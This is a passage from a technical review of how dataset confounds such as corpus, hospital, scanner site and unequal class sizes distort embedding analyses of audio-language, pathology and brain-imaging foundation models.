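- u(ℓ) is how much more or less active it is in one language, whatever the emotion.
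- b(e) is the effect of the emotion that all the languages share.
- γ(ℓ, e) is the remaining effect of that emotion in that language.

The shared part is the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and γ, and the rest is the language-specific part.

| Model | Shared | Language-specific |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 59% | 41% |
| Kimi-Audio | 52% | 48% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 43% | 57% |
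| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30% | 70% |

These figures exclude the estimated noise from having few clips, which made up 13–22% of the raw variation in γ. They cover the 0.5% of neurons with the clearest emotion preference when all languages are pooled. Pooling favours neurons that respond similarly across languages, so the specific part may be larger among other neurons.

### One corpus per language

The formula attributes γ to language, but γ also contains every other difference between the corpora that affects emotion. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBox*, a benchmark of 32 emotional speech corpora, list whether each corpus comes from actors, television or other sources. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) describes the English and Mandarin podcast corpora as naturalistic, meaning that the speakers weren't acting out emotions for a recording. Using these descriptions, the design for nine of the twelve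 languages looks like this:

| Language | Acted | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | ASED | |
| Bengali | SUBESCO | |
| English | | MSP-Podcast |
| French | CaFE | |
| German | EmoDB | |
| Italian | Emozionalmente | |
| Mandarin | | BIIC-Podcast |
| Persian | ShEMO | |
| Russian | RESD | |

Moroccan Arabic, Polish and Urdu also have one corpus each, none of which is in EmoBox.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes language inseparable from speaking style, recording channel and speaker population. After the main experiments, they compared the languages' γ values. Similarity between languages followed the split between acted and naturalistic corpora at least as strongly as it followed language relatedness. They give no figures, so the strength of this pattern is hard to judge.

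Only the English and Mandarin corpora in the table are naturalistic, and these are also the only two languages that all four models officially support. If their γ values are alike, the cause could be the podcast recordings or the models' training.

### Why statistical adjustment can't help

Suppose γ is the sum of a language effect L and a recording effect C. With one corpus per language, the data only ever reveal L + C. If a neuron's preference for anger is 0.2 stronger in English than in French, all of these explanations fit equally well:

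| Difference due to language | Difference due to recording | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

More clips would give a more precise measure of the combined effect of language and corpus, but wouldn't show how much comes from each. With twelve languages, a regression would have to estimate 24 effects, one per language and one per corpus, from 12 totals. Subtracting each corpus's average doesn't help, because this also removes the language's average. This is the extreme case of the device-effect formula, where one group always used one device and the other group never did.

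A researcher can estimate the recording effect by adding an assumption, for example that recordings differ only in being acted or naturalistic and that this difference is unrelated to which languages are in each group. The estimate would then be the average difference between acted and naturalistic corpora. But these data can't test that assumption, and the models' official support for English and Mandarin is a reason to doubt it.

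### Which conclusions survive

Findings about what languages share are much more reliable than findings about how they differ. The English neurons were identified using podcasts, while EmoBox lists all four test corpora as acted. If these neurons also matter in the test corpora, they do so despite a change in both language and recording type.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by setting the chosen neurons to zero. On average, accuracy on an emotion fell further when they switched off its own neurons than when they switched off those of other emotions. For the English neurons, the average difference in the four test languages was 5.6 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Their preferred method, which pools evidence from all eight languages and slightly penalises neurons whose scores vary between them, gave differences of 7.9 to 19.3 points. So the models use some of the same neurons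 to recognise emotion across languages, although those neurons might respond to something as simple as the loudness of angry speech.

Because each language comes from its own corpus, the findings about differences are claims about corpora. The low overlap is between neurons from different corpora, and the 41–70% is corpus-specific. If the language and recording effects are unrelated, language could account for at most that figure. Zhao and colleagues also removed one language at a time from the pool, which weakened the results in other languages by uneven amounts. They treat this as evidence that the corpora contribute different information, but caution against reading it as a ranking of which languages help which.

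Corpora can differ in this way even within one language. In an earlier study, *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, three of the same researchers (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) used only English speech, from acted, television and podcast corpora. They chose neurons on one corpus and switched them off on another. Performance on the matching emotion often dropped most, but the effect was much weaker between some corpora than others, and it transferred least reliably for neutral speech. Language can't explain these differences, so some of the "language-specific" part in the later study probably isn't due to language either.

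Corpus effects can be large in spoken language identification. Dey, Sahidullah and Saha (2022), in *An Overview of Indian Spoken Language Recognition from Machine Learning Perspective*, warn that a classifier may learn to recognise rooms instead of languages if each language has its own recording environment. In *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition* (2021), the same researchers trained a system on one corpus of Indian languages and tested it on another. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common, rose from 11.8% to 43.3%; guessing would give 50%. The corpora differed in background noise and average frequency content.

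### Crossing language with recording type

The solution is a crossed design, in which the same language appears under more than one recording condition and the same condition appears in more than one language. Suppose a neuron's preference for anger over neutral speech had these values:

| Language | Acted | Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mandarin | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The preference is 0.1 stronger in English than in Mandarin for both kinds of recording, and 0.2 stronger in acted speech than in podcasts for both languages. A researcher who had only English podcasts and acted Mandarin would compare 0.3 with 0.4 and wrongly conclude that the preference is stronger in Mandarin.

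Adding acted English would reveal the mistake. Comparing it with the English podcasts keeps the language fixed, and comparing it with acted Mandarin keeps the recording type fixed. Mandarin podcasts, the fourth combination, would then show whether acting has the same effect in both languages. Zhao and colleagues also say that separating the two effects requires corpora of different types in at least one language.

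The data for this already exist for English and Mandarin. EmoBox includes ten acted English corpora, plus one from television and one from podcasts. For Mandarin it has one acted corpus and two from television, and BIIC-Podcast could be added. The simplest extension of the neuron study would be to add an acted English corpus such as CREMA-D, which has 91 speakers, so that researchers could compare English directly with the other acted corpora. French, German and Italian have only acted corpora in EmoBox, so comparing recording types within those languages would require other data.

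Two corpora of the same type still differ in their microphones, scripts, labelling and speakers. The acted Mandarin corpus, CASIA, has only four speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 features from SAVEE, an English corpus that also has four speakers. It recognised emotions with 84.4% accuracy when training and test clips came from the same people, but 58.8% when the test speaker was new. An apparent emotion pattern in four voices may therefore partly reflect the speakers, and several corpora in each cell would be better than one.

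New recordings could be matched more closely. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), which tests detectors of synthetic speech in 66 languages, includes no genuine speech because clips from existing datasets would let a detector distinguish the datasets rather than real speech from fake. The paper calls for genuine recordings with comparable languages, speakers, texts and channels.

### Six corpora of emotion, accent and speech disorders

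A similar problem arises when each attribute, rather than each language, has its own corpora. Kashyap and Pathirana (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Speech Representation Spaces*, asked whether signs of a speech disorder can be separated from a foreign accent, since a screening tool that confuses them could wrongly flag healthy non-native speakers. They used six corpora, each for only one attribute: RAVDESS and IEMOCAP for emotion, L2-ARCTIC and the GMU Speech Accent Archive for accent, and UA-Speech and MDVR-KCL for speech disorders.

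The features are hand-built acoustic measures, not hidden states. The emotional set includes pitch and energy, the linguistic set includes vocal-tract resonances and rhythm, and the pathological set includes small irregularities in the voice. Kashyap and Pathirana leave neural models to future work, so their results are not evidence about how such models organise speech.

They reduced each feature set to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then ran k-means with three clusters. They did this for all eight ways of choosing one corpus per attribute. To test stability, they repeated the clustering 20 times on 80% of the data and compared the results with the original clusters using ARI.

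| Feature set | Number of features | Mean silhouette | Mean stability (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 28 | 0.250 | 0.82 |
| Pathological | 16 | 0.141 | 0.64 |
| Linguistic | 33 | 0.077 | 0.51 |

Kashyap and Pathirana conclude that emotional features form the tightest clusters. But k-means produced the three clusters, and they needn't correspond to emotions (RAVDESS alone has eight). The attribute, features and corpora also all change from row to row, and silhouettes from different feature spaces aren't directly comparable. The stability test shows that the clusters don't depend on a few clips, but clusters caused by microphone differences would be just as stable, because every subsample contains the same microphones.

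The eight combinations also provide less evidence than eight independent tests would, because they reuse the same six corpora. For example, the paper's measure of how well t-SNE preserved each point's neighbours takes only two values for the pathological features, 0.926 whenever UA-Speech is used and 0.826 whenever MDVR-KCL is used.

To measure confusion between disorders and accents, Kashyap and Pathirana reduced both feature sets to ten dimensions with principal component analysis. They don't explain how they put two sets of different measurements on the same axes. They then calculated the overlap, the share of pathological samples within two standard deviations of the centre of a linguistic cluster, which was between 0.135 and 0.206. When they pooled the samples and shuffled the "pathological" and "linguistic" labels 200 times, the overlap averaged about 0.06.

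They take the observed overlap as real but limited, and describe the two kinds of feature as separable. However, shuffling the labels mixes the two sets completely, and the shuffled sets scored only 0.06, so an overlap below 0.21 is not evidence of separation. Low scores are normal for this measure because, in ten dimensions, only about 5% of a round, normally distributed cloud lies within two standard deviations of its own centre.

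The permutation test doesn't control for corpus either. A test that did would shuffle labels only among samples from the same corpus, but here every sample in a corpus has the same label, so shuffling would change nothing. The overlap was 0.179–0.206 with L2-ARCTIC as the accent corpus and 0.135–0.154 with the GMU archive. Kashyap and Pathirana attribute the difference to the archive's greater diversity, with 2,140 speakers against 24, but the two corpora may also differ in how they were recorded. Testing whether disorders can be told apart from accents would require native and non-native speakers, with and without a disorder, all recorded in the same way.

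## Pathology slides and brain scans: measuring how far the hospital or scanner shapes the embedding

In medical imaging datasets, several hospitals often supply samples of the same disease, and most hospitals supply samples of more than one disease. Multilingual speech studies lack this overlap. Because the imaging datasets also list the hospital for every sample, researchers can label each embedding by disease and by hospital, then measure which label better fits the arrangement of the embeddings.

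Differences between hospitals are easy to see in pathology slides. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them pink and purple and scan them, and the colours vary with the staining procedure and the scanner. Pathology foundation models are large networks that learn from many such scans, mostly without labels. They turn a small square of a slide, called a patch or tile, into an embedding that researchers can use for tasks such as detecting cancer.

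### Counting neighbours

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. Data existed for 20 of the 25 combinations, and each of those 20 supplied ten slides with ten patches per slide. Each cancer came from a different organ, so the cancer type could be identified from the organ alone.

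For every patch, they found the k patches with the closest embeddings by cosine distance, using k = 50. Their robustness index is

R_k = (neighbours with the same cancer type, summed over all patches) / (neighbours from the same centre, summed over all patches).

Suppose 5 of a patch's 10 nearest neighbours share its cancer type and 8 share its centre (a neighbour can count towards both). The ratio is 5/8 = 0.625, so the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which patches are close.

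Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. Even for Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6% with the shorter of its two embeddings. The paper doesn't mention keeping all patches from one slide in the same fold, so these accuracies may be affected by the same kind of leakage as the TORGO probe. However, recognising a slide would help the classifier predict both labels, since each slide has one centre and one cancer type.

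The centre also affected which mistakes a classifier made. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They then examined the errors on breast and colon cancer, the two types with slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

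Some of the grouping by centre may be biological, because hospitals treat different patients. De Jong and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly remove the centre's influence from the embeddings afterwards.

### What random neighbours would score

The ratio expected by chance depends on the number of classes and centres, so 1 is not always the right dividing line. With two equally common classes and four equally common centres, a random neighbour shares a patch's class with probability 0.5 and its centre with probability 0.25. Random embeddings would therefore score 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. In general, B equal classes and C equal centres give a baseline of C/B.

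Suppose a model scored 1.2 on that dataset because 60% of neighbours shared the class and 50% shared the centre. Sharing the centre would be twice as common as expected by chance and sharing the class only 1.2 times as common, even though the score would suggest that biology dominates.

De Jong and colleagues' dataset happens to have a baseline of exactly 1. Its five cancer types appear in 5, 5, 3, 3 and 4 combinations, and its five centres in 5, 3, 5, 4 and 3. Because both lists contain the same numbers, a random neighbour has the same chance of sharing the cancer type as of sharing the centre, about 21%. Virchow2's score of 1.2 is therefore above chance, but the same score on another dataset might not be. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the same ratio with k = 25, alongside a silhouette-based site score. Its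 ratios need a baseline calculated from its own classes and centres.

### How the later index handles chance

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark with a revised index. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out the revised calculation, which uses only two kinds of neighbour:

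- A cross-centre match has the same biological class but comes from a different centre.
- A same-centre mismatch has a different class but comes from the same centre.

The new index divides the number of cross-centre matches by the total number of both kinds of match, so it runs from 0 to 1. It excludes neighbours that share both labels, because either label could explain why they are close, and neighbours that share neither. It also excludes patches from the same slide, much as a speech study might exclude clips from the same speaker.

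In the example, five of the ten neighbours have the same class and eight come from the same centre, so at least three must share both. If exactly three do, there are two cross-centre matches and five same-centre mismatches, and the new index is 2/7, or 0.29. If all five neighbours of the same class also come from the same centre, there are no cross-centre matches and the index is 0. The old ratio is 0.625 in both cases.

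The revision doesn't remove the dependence on the number of classes and centres. With B classes, C centres and equal groups, a random neighbour has the same class but a different centre with probability (C − 1)/(BC), and the same centre but a different class with probability (B − 1)/(BC). The chance baseline is therefore (C − 1)/(B + C − 2).

| Dataset | Classes | Centres | Old ratio by chance | New index by chance |
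|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (breast lymph nodes) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TCGA-4x4 (four cancers) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tolkach-ESCA (oesophagus) | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| The example above | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |

The first three datasets come from PathoROB. For two of them, 0.5 is the right dividing line. On the other, Tolkach-ESCA, a score of 0.4 would still be above chance, even though it would mean that same-centre mismatches outnumber cross-centre matches.

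The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports robustness problems in all 20 models tested. According to a figure caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, linear probes could recover the medical centre of origin for most patches from every model.

### Measuring distances instead of counting

Grisi and colleagues object that counting neighbours ignores how far away they are, and that pooling the counts hides differences between samples. Many patches also contribute nothing to the score. On Camelyon, PathoROB's procedure for choosing k gives 11, and a patch's 11 nearest neighbours often all share both its labels. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had at least one neighbour of either useful kind, so two models' scores can be based on different sets of patches.

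Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each kind. If d_match is the mean distance to the five cross-centre matches and d_mismatch is the mean distance to the five same-centre mismatches, the patch's margin is

(d_mismatch − d_match) / (d_mismatch + d_match).

For example, mean distances of 0.3 to the mismatches and 0.2 to the matches give a margin of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when patches of the same class from another centre are closer than patches of another class from the same centre, and negative when they are farther away.

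Chance also affects this score, though probably less. Each patch in Tolkach-ESCA has about 2,500 possible same-centre mismatches and 1,000 possible cross-centre matches, and the five nearest of 2,500 random points tend to be slightly closer than the five nearest of 1,000. Random embeddings would therefore score a little below 0. This bias can't explain the positive medians that all 20 models had on this dataset.

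On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology models and negative for seven:

| Model | Class accuracy | Centre accuracy | New index | Median CRoMa | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
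| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier identifies tumours equally well from CONCH and Hibou-L embeddings, but the two sets of embeddings are arranged very differently. High accuracy on the biological label therefore doesn't show that biology is the main influence on distances. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models. Training on pathology images improved tumour recognition, but in many models it also seems to have strengthened the influence of the centre.

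The criticism of neighbour counts matters more for individual patches than for ranking models. CRoMa and the PathoROB index ranked the models almost identically on Camelyon, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean the same order). Ranking them by how accurately a classifier identifies the centre gave nearly the reverse order. CRoMa's main advantage is that it gives every patch a score. For instance, Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median score, but CONCH has many more patches for which the centre outweighs the class.

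### Does the centre mislead a classifier?

Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the margins predict shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. They trained linear probes to predict the biological class from frozen embeddings. Across training sets, they varied the association between class and centre from none to perfect, while keeping the number of examples from each class and each centre fixed. They then tested the probes on balanced data from centres in the training set.

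Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy as class and centre became more closely linked. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets, and 0.64 to 0.85 when the test data came from new centres or cohorts. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well as CRoMa did in the balanced test. Both measures therefore help predict how a new classifier will use the embeddings, which the speech studies had not shown with silhouettes and probe accuracies alone.

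Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, ran a harsher version of this test. Their training set had normal tissue only from Radboud UMC and tumours only from UMC Utrecht, and their test set reversed this. Probes on the standard pathology models scored close to 0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They scored far below guessing because they had learned to recognise the hospital, and so nearly always ranked normal tissue as more likely to be tumour than the tumours themselves.

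### Describing the tissue in words

Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, GLMP, to remove the hospital's influence by describing the image in text and embedding the text. GLMP uses Virchow2 to group each slide's patches into ten clusters, then gives examples from each cluster to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images. It prompts Gemini to describe the cells and tissue and leave out technical artefacts. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding, and each patch's final embedding is a weighted average of its slide's ten description embeddings.

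The PathoROB index was computed on a balanced subset of CAMELYON16 with ten slides for each combination of tissue class and hospital, 40 in all, so its chance baseline is 0.5. A linear probe trained to identify the hospital was tested on a larger sample from the same dataset.

| Model | PathoROB index | Hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 0.789 | 62.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.773 | 99.98% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.697 | 99.99% |
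| UNI2-h | 0.202 | 99.99% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.024 | 99.99% |

GLMP and Virchow2 have almost the same robustness index, and with only 40 slides the difference of 0.016 means little. But a probe can identify the hospital almost perfectly from Virchow2's embeddings and only slightly better than chance from GLMP's. A good robustness index therefore doesn't show that the embeddings contain no information about the hospital, because a probe can detect information that distances barely reflect, as with accent in the earlier four-clip example. In the reversed test, GLMP's performance on CAMELYON16 did not fall, while Virchow2 was among the models whose probes failed.

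When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini to describe staining and scanner artefacts as well, the hospital accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, which supports the idea that the original descriptions filter out the hospital. The drawback of the filter is that GLMP scored lower than Virchow2 at telling tumour from normal tissue (0.965 compared with 0.994) when the training and test slides came from both hospitals.

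### Brain scans and PERMANOVA

Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two models that turn these scans into one embedding per person. BrainLM learns by filling in hidden parts of the activity recorded from 424 brain regions. SwiFT takes the full sequence of three-dimensional images and learns by comparing pairs of examples. For comparison, Tao and colleagues used functional network connectivity (FNC), a traditional set of features that records how closely activity in each pair of regions is correlated.

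They measured the influence of site and diagnosis with PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) on Euclidean distances. It compares variation between groups with variation within them:

1. Add up the squared distances between all pairs of points and divide by the number of points, N. This is the total variation.
2. Do the same within each group, dividing by the group's size, and add the results. This is the within-group variation.
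3. Subtract the within-group variation from the total to get the between-group variation.
4. With g groups, calculate pseudo-F = (between / (g − 1)) / (within / (N − g)).
5. Compare the result with the values from many shuffles of the labels.

For the four clips at 0, 2, 5 and 7, the squared distances between pairs sum to 116, so the total variation is 116/4 = 29. Grouping 0 with 2 and 5 with 7 puts 4 of that variation within the groups and 25 between them, so pseudo-F is 25/(4/2) = 12.5. Grouping 0 with 5 and 2 with 7 swaps the two amounts, so pseudo-F is 4/(25/2) = 0.32. In a large dataset, labels that carry no information give a pseudo-F near 1.

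Pseudo-F is awkward for comparing site with diagnosis because it depends on the number of groups. The between-group variation as a share of the total is easier to compare. Using the participant numbers that Tao and colleagues give, one can calculate this share from each pseudo-F:

| Dataset | Features | Site pseudo-F | Diagnosis pseudo-F | Site share | Diagnosis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN (schizophrenia, 7 sites) | FNC | 1.74 | 12.52 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
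| | BrainLM | 717.35 | 0.15 | 93.2% | less than 0.1% |
| | SwiFT | 6.78 | 8.24 | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| ADHD-200 (9 sites) | FNC | 29.65 | 11.80 | 24.0% | 1.5% |
| | BrainLM | 523.81 | 26.41 | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| | SwiFT | 131.93 | 6.48 | 58.4% | 0.8% |

In SwiFT's results on FBIRN, diagnosis has a higher pseudo-F than site, but site accounts for over four times as much of the variation. By chance, the seven sites would account for about 1.9% of the variation and the two diagnoses for about 0.3%, so both shares are well above chance.

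The site share is much higher for BrainLM than for FNC in both datasets, so the scanner differences are not simply carried over from the traditional features. But a single distant group can account for most of the squared distance, so a large share doesn't mean that every site forms its own cluster. On FBIRN, one site used a different make of scanner and lay far from the others, and the best classifier using BrainLM's embeddings identified a scan's site only 56.7% of the time.

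### Predicting site and diagnosis

Tao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the ADHD-200 embeddings. They repeated this after applying ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts each site's averages and spread to make the sites more alike. The table gives results for a linear classifier and for one that can draw curved boundaries:

| Model and classifier | Site | Diagnosis | Site after ComBat | Diagnosis after ComBat |
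|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.3% | 66.7% | 28.5% | 65.8% |
| BrainLM, curved | 89.9% | 67.5% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.5% | 71.1% | 25.4% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT, curved | 85.1% | 68.4% | 52.2% | 65.8% |

The diagnosis scores are little better than those of simple rules. Of the 760 participants, 488 are controls, so always answering "control" would be right 64% of the time. Two sites supplied no patients, so the site helps predict the diagnosis. Giving each participant the most common diagnosis at their site would be right 67% of the time, about the same as BrainLM. SwiFT scores slightly higher, at 71.1%, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of 228 people, which is too small to make much of a four-point difference.

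ComBat reduced the linear classifiers' accuracy at identifying the site to about 28%, the share of participants from the largest site. The nonlinear classifiers still identified the site far more often than that, so matching averages and spread had not removed all the differences between sites. A researcher who checked only with a linear probe might have concluded that the correction had worked.

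Diagnosis accuracy can be misleading when all the patients come from one site and all the controls from another. Tao and colleagues gave a classifier SwiFT embeddings of controls from Peking 1 and patients from KKI, and it separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was also 100% with the sites swapped, and when the classifier had to distinguish Peking 1 controls from KKI controls. Within Peking 1 alone, diagnosis accuracy was 76.9%, compared with about 72% for always answering "control".

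### When the scanner is the same

Peking University contributed three batches to ADHD-200, all with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch formed the most distinct cluster of the three in BrainLM's embeddings. Its participants were older on average (13.2 years, against 11.2 and 12.1) and all male. Sex can't easily explain the separation from the second batch, which had only one girl among 67 participants. Tao and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and found little change in the clusters.

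The cause could be a difference in recruitment, scanning procedure or something else that the dataset doesn't record. Similarly, using the same microphone model for everyone in a speech study may not be enough, so the date, room and session of each recording are also worth noting.

### Applying this to speech

Most of the speech studies above could not have made these comparisons, because they had no separate recording label or had one that coincided with the attribute. In the emotion study with one corpus per language, two clips share a language exactly when they share a corpus. De Jong and colleagues' ratio would therefore be exactly 1 for any model, since the same neighbours would count in its numerator and denominator. The PathoROB index would be 0/0, because no two clips in the same language could come from different corpora.

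TORGO's two microphones do allow such a comparison. At layer 13 of Whisper, a researcher could measure how far a patient's clip is from other patients' clips recorded on the other microphone and from controls' clips recorded on the same microphone. If the controls' clips were usually closer, the microphone would have more influence than dysarthria on distances at that layer.

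## Unequal groups: how class size changes cluster scores

Speech datasets rarely contain equal numbers of examples from each class. VoxCeleb1 is a large collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. One of its test sets, VoxCeleb1-H, has 799 American speakers, 215 British, 18 Irish and 5 Italian, according to *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets* (2022). In TORGO, about 65% of the clips come from typical speakers. Unequal class sizes can change a cluster score even if every group keeps the same shape and position, much as the numbers of classes and centres changed the chance level of the neighbour counts in pathology.

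### Two ways to average silhouettes

The usual silhouette score, the micro-average, counts each point once, so a class with nine times as many points has nine times the weight. If class k has n_k of the N points and a mean silhouette of S_k, then

micro-average = (n_1/N) × S_1 + (n_2/N) × S_2 + … + (n_K/N) × S_K.

The macro-average gives all K classes the same weight:

macro-average = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_K) / K.

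Suppose that, on average, each typical speaker's clip is 7 units from the other typical speakers' clips, each patient's clip is 9.8 units from the other patients' clips, and every clip is 10 units from the clips of the opposite group. The silhouette score is then (10 − 7)/10 = 0.30 for the typical speakers' clips and (10 − 9.8)/10 = 0.02 for the patients' clips, which are more scattered.

| Typical clips | Patients' clips | Micro-average | Macro-average |
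|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.160 | 0.16 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.202 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.272 | 0.16 |

The distances are the same in every row. A researcher who started with equal classes and then recorded many more typical speakers could see the micro-average rise from 0.16 to 0.272 and wrongly conclude that the model separates the groups better.

With two classes, the micro-average exceeds the macro-average by (n_1/N − 0.5) × (S_1 − S_2). The two averages are equal if the classes are the same size or have the same mean silhouette. At roughly TORGO's proportions, the difference in this example is only 0.04, so unequal classes are probably a smaller concern in the Whisper study than shared speakers or background noise.

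### Adding 5,000 points to one cluster

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested both averages on four round clusters of artificial data, A to D, with 100 points each. C and D overlapped, and B lay some distance from the others. Both averages were 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to B raised the micro-average by 41%, to about 0.88, and left the macro-average almost unchanged.

These figures imply that B's mean silhouette was about 0.90, while the other three clusters averaged about 0.53. C and D overlapped as much as before, but they now made up only 200 of the 5,400 points. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues instead placed B close to A and D and added 5,000 points there, the micro-average fell and the macro-average again stayed about the same.

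They also ran k-means on eight real datasets, giving it the true number of classes. The two averages were similar on most of them, but differed on the two with the most unequal groups:

| Dataset | Smallest group / largest group | Micro-average | Macro-average | ARI with true classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Glass (types of glass) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
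| Covertype (types of forest) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Glass appears much better clustered than Covertype by the micro-average but slightly worse by the macro-average. Neither average measures whether the clusters match the true classes, and the low ARI values mean that they mostly don't match on these two datasets.

Papers often report a silhouette score without specifying which average they use. The scikit-learn library computes only the micro-average, while the R package ClusterCrit computes the macro-average. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same hidden states with standard software and report different scores.

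### Why the sample has to be balanced too

Computing silhouettes requires the distance between every pair of points, which is slow for large datasets, so researchers often use a random sample. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that existing Python and R libraries offer only uniform sampling, in which every point has the same chance of selection. Uniform sampling can undo the benefit of the macro-average.

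A uniform sample of 100 from the 5,400 points above contains, on average, fewer than two points from each small cluster. Any given small cluster is absent from about 15% of such samples and is therefore left out of their macro-averages. In another 29%, the cluster has a single point, which gets a silhouette of 0 by convention, and this 0 has a weight of a quarter or more in the macro-average. In the experiments, macro-averages from uniform samples fluctuated more as B grew.

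Pavlopoulos and colleagues solve this by sampling the same number of points from each cluster, here 25 from each of the four. This works because a silhouette depends on mean distances to whole clusters. The mean distance to 25 random points from B is close to the mean distance to all 5,100, so sampling removes B's extra weight without changing its position much. Their scores stayed close to the full macro-average even when they sampled only 2% of the data.

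When every class has the same number of sampled points, the micro-average and macro-average are identical, so scikit-learn's `silhouette_score` gives the right answer. For speech, it also makes sense to spread the sample evenly over the speakers in each class, because otherwise one person could supply most of a class's 25 clips.

### When the silhouette misses small groups

Researchers also use silhouettes to choose the number of clusters, by running an algorithm with two clusters, then three, and so on, and keeping the number with the highest score. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried this on four artificial groups, three with 100 points and one with 2,300. Only the macro-average peaked at four clusters, the correct number. After they reduced the large group to 100 points, both averages peaked at four.

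However, the macro-average didn't reliably solve the problem on real data. It gave the true number of classes in only two of the eight datasets, compared with one for the micro-average.

Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, studied unequal groups in networks of linked points, called nodes. They linked nodes in the same group with one fixed probability and nodes in different groups with a lower one. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the nodes into 2 to 20 clusters, and kept the number of clusters with the highest micro-averaged silhouette. In the unequal networks with three groups, one group held 80% of the nodes and the others 10% each. In those with eight groups, one held 65% and the others 5% each.

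The table shows how often this procedure chose the correct number of groups in 200 simulated networks of 600 nodes:

| Link probability within groups | Link probability between groups | 3 equal groups | 3 unequal groups | 8 equal groups | 8 unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 100% | 77% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |
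| 0.3 | 0.15 | 100% | 44% | 54% | 0% |

With three unequal groups, the procedure often chose two clusters, merging the small groups. The 77% and 71% are less encouraging than they look. In the networks counted in the 71%, the median ARI between the clusters and the true groups was only 0.29. Teng and colleagues found that in such cases the algorithm had chosen the right number of clusters but had put many nodes from the small groups into the large one.

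They attribute the merging to the micro-average, in which the large group counts most. This probably isn't the whole explanation for the networks in the first row. Teng and colleagues set the distance between two nodes to 0 if they are linked and 1 if they aren't, so a node in those networks is on average 0.4 from its own group and 0.9 from the others. With these averages, the three true groups would score about 0.56, and merging the small ones would lower the score to about 0.50, so the silhouette should favour the true groups if the algorithm finds them.

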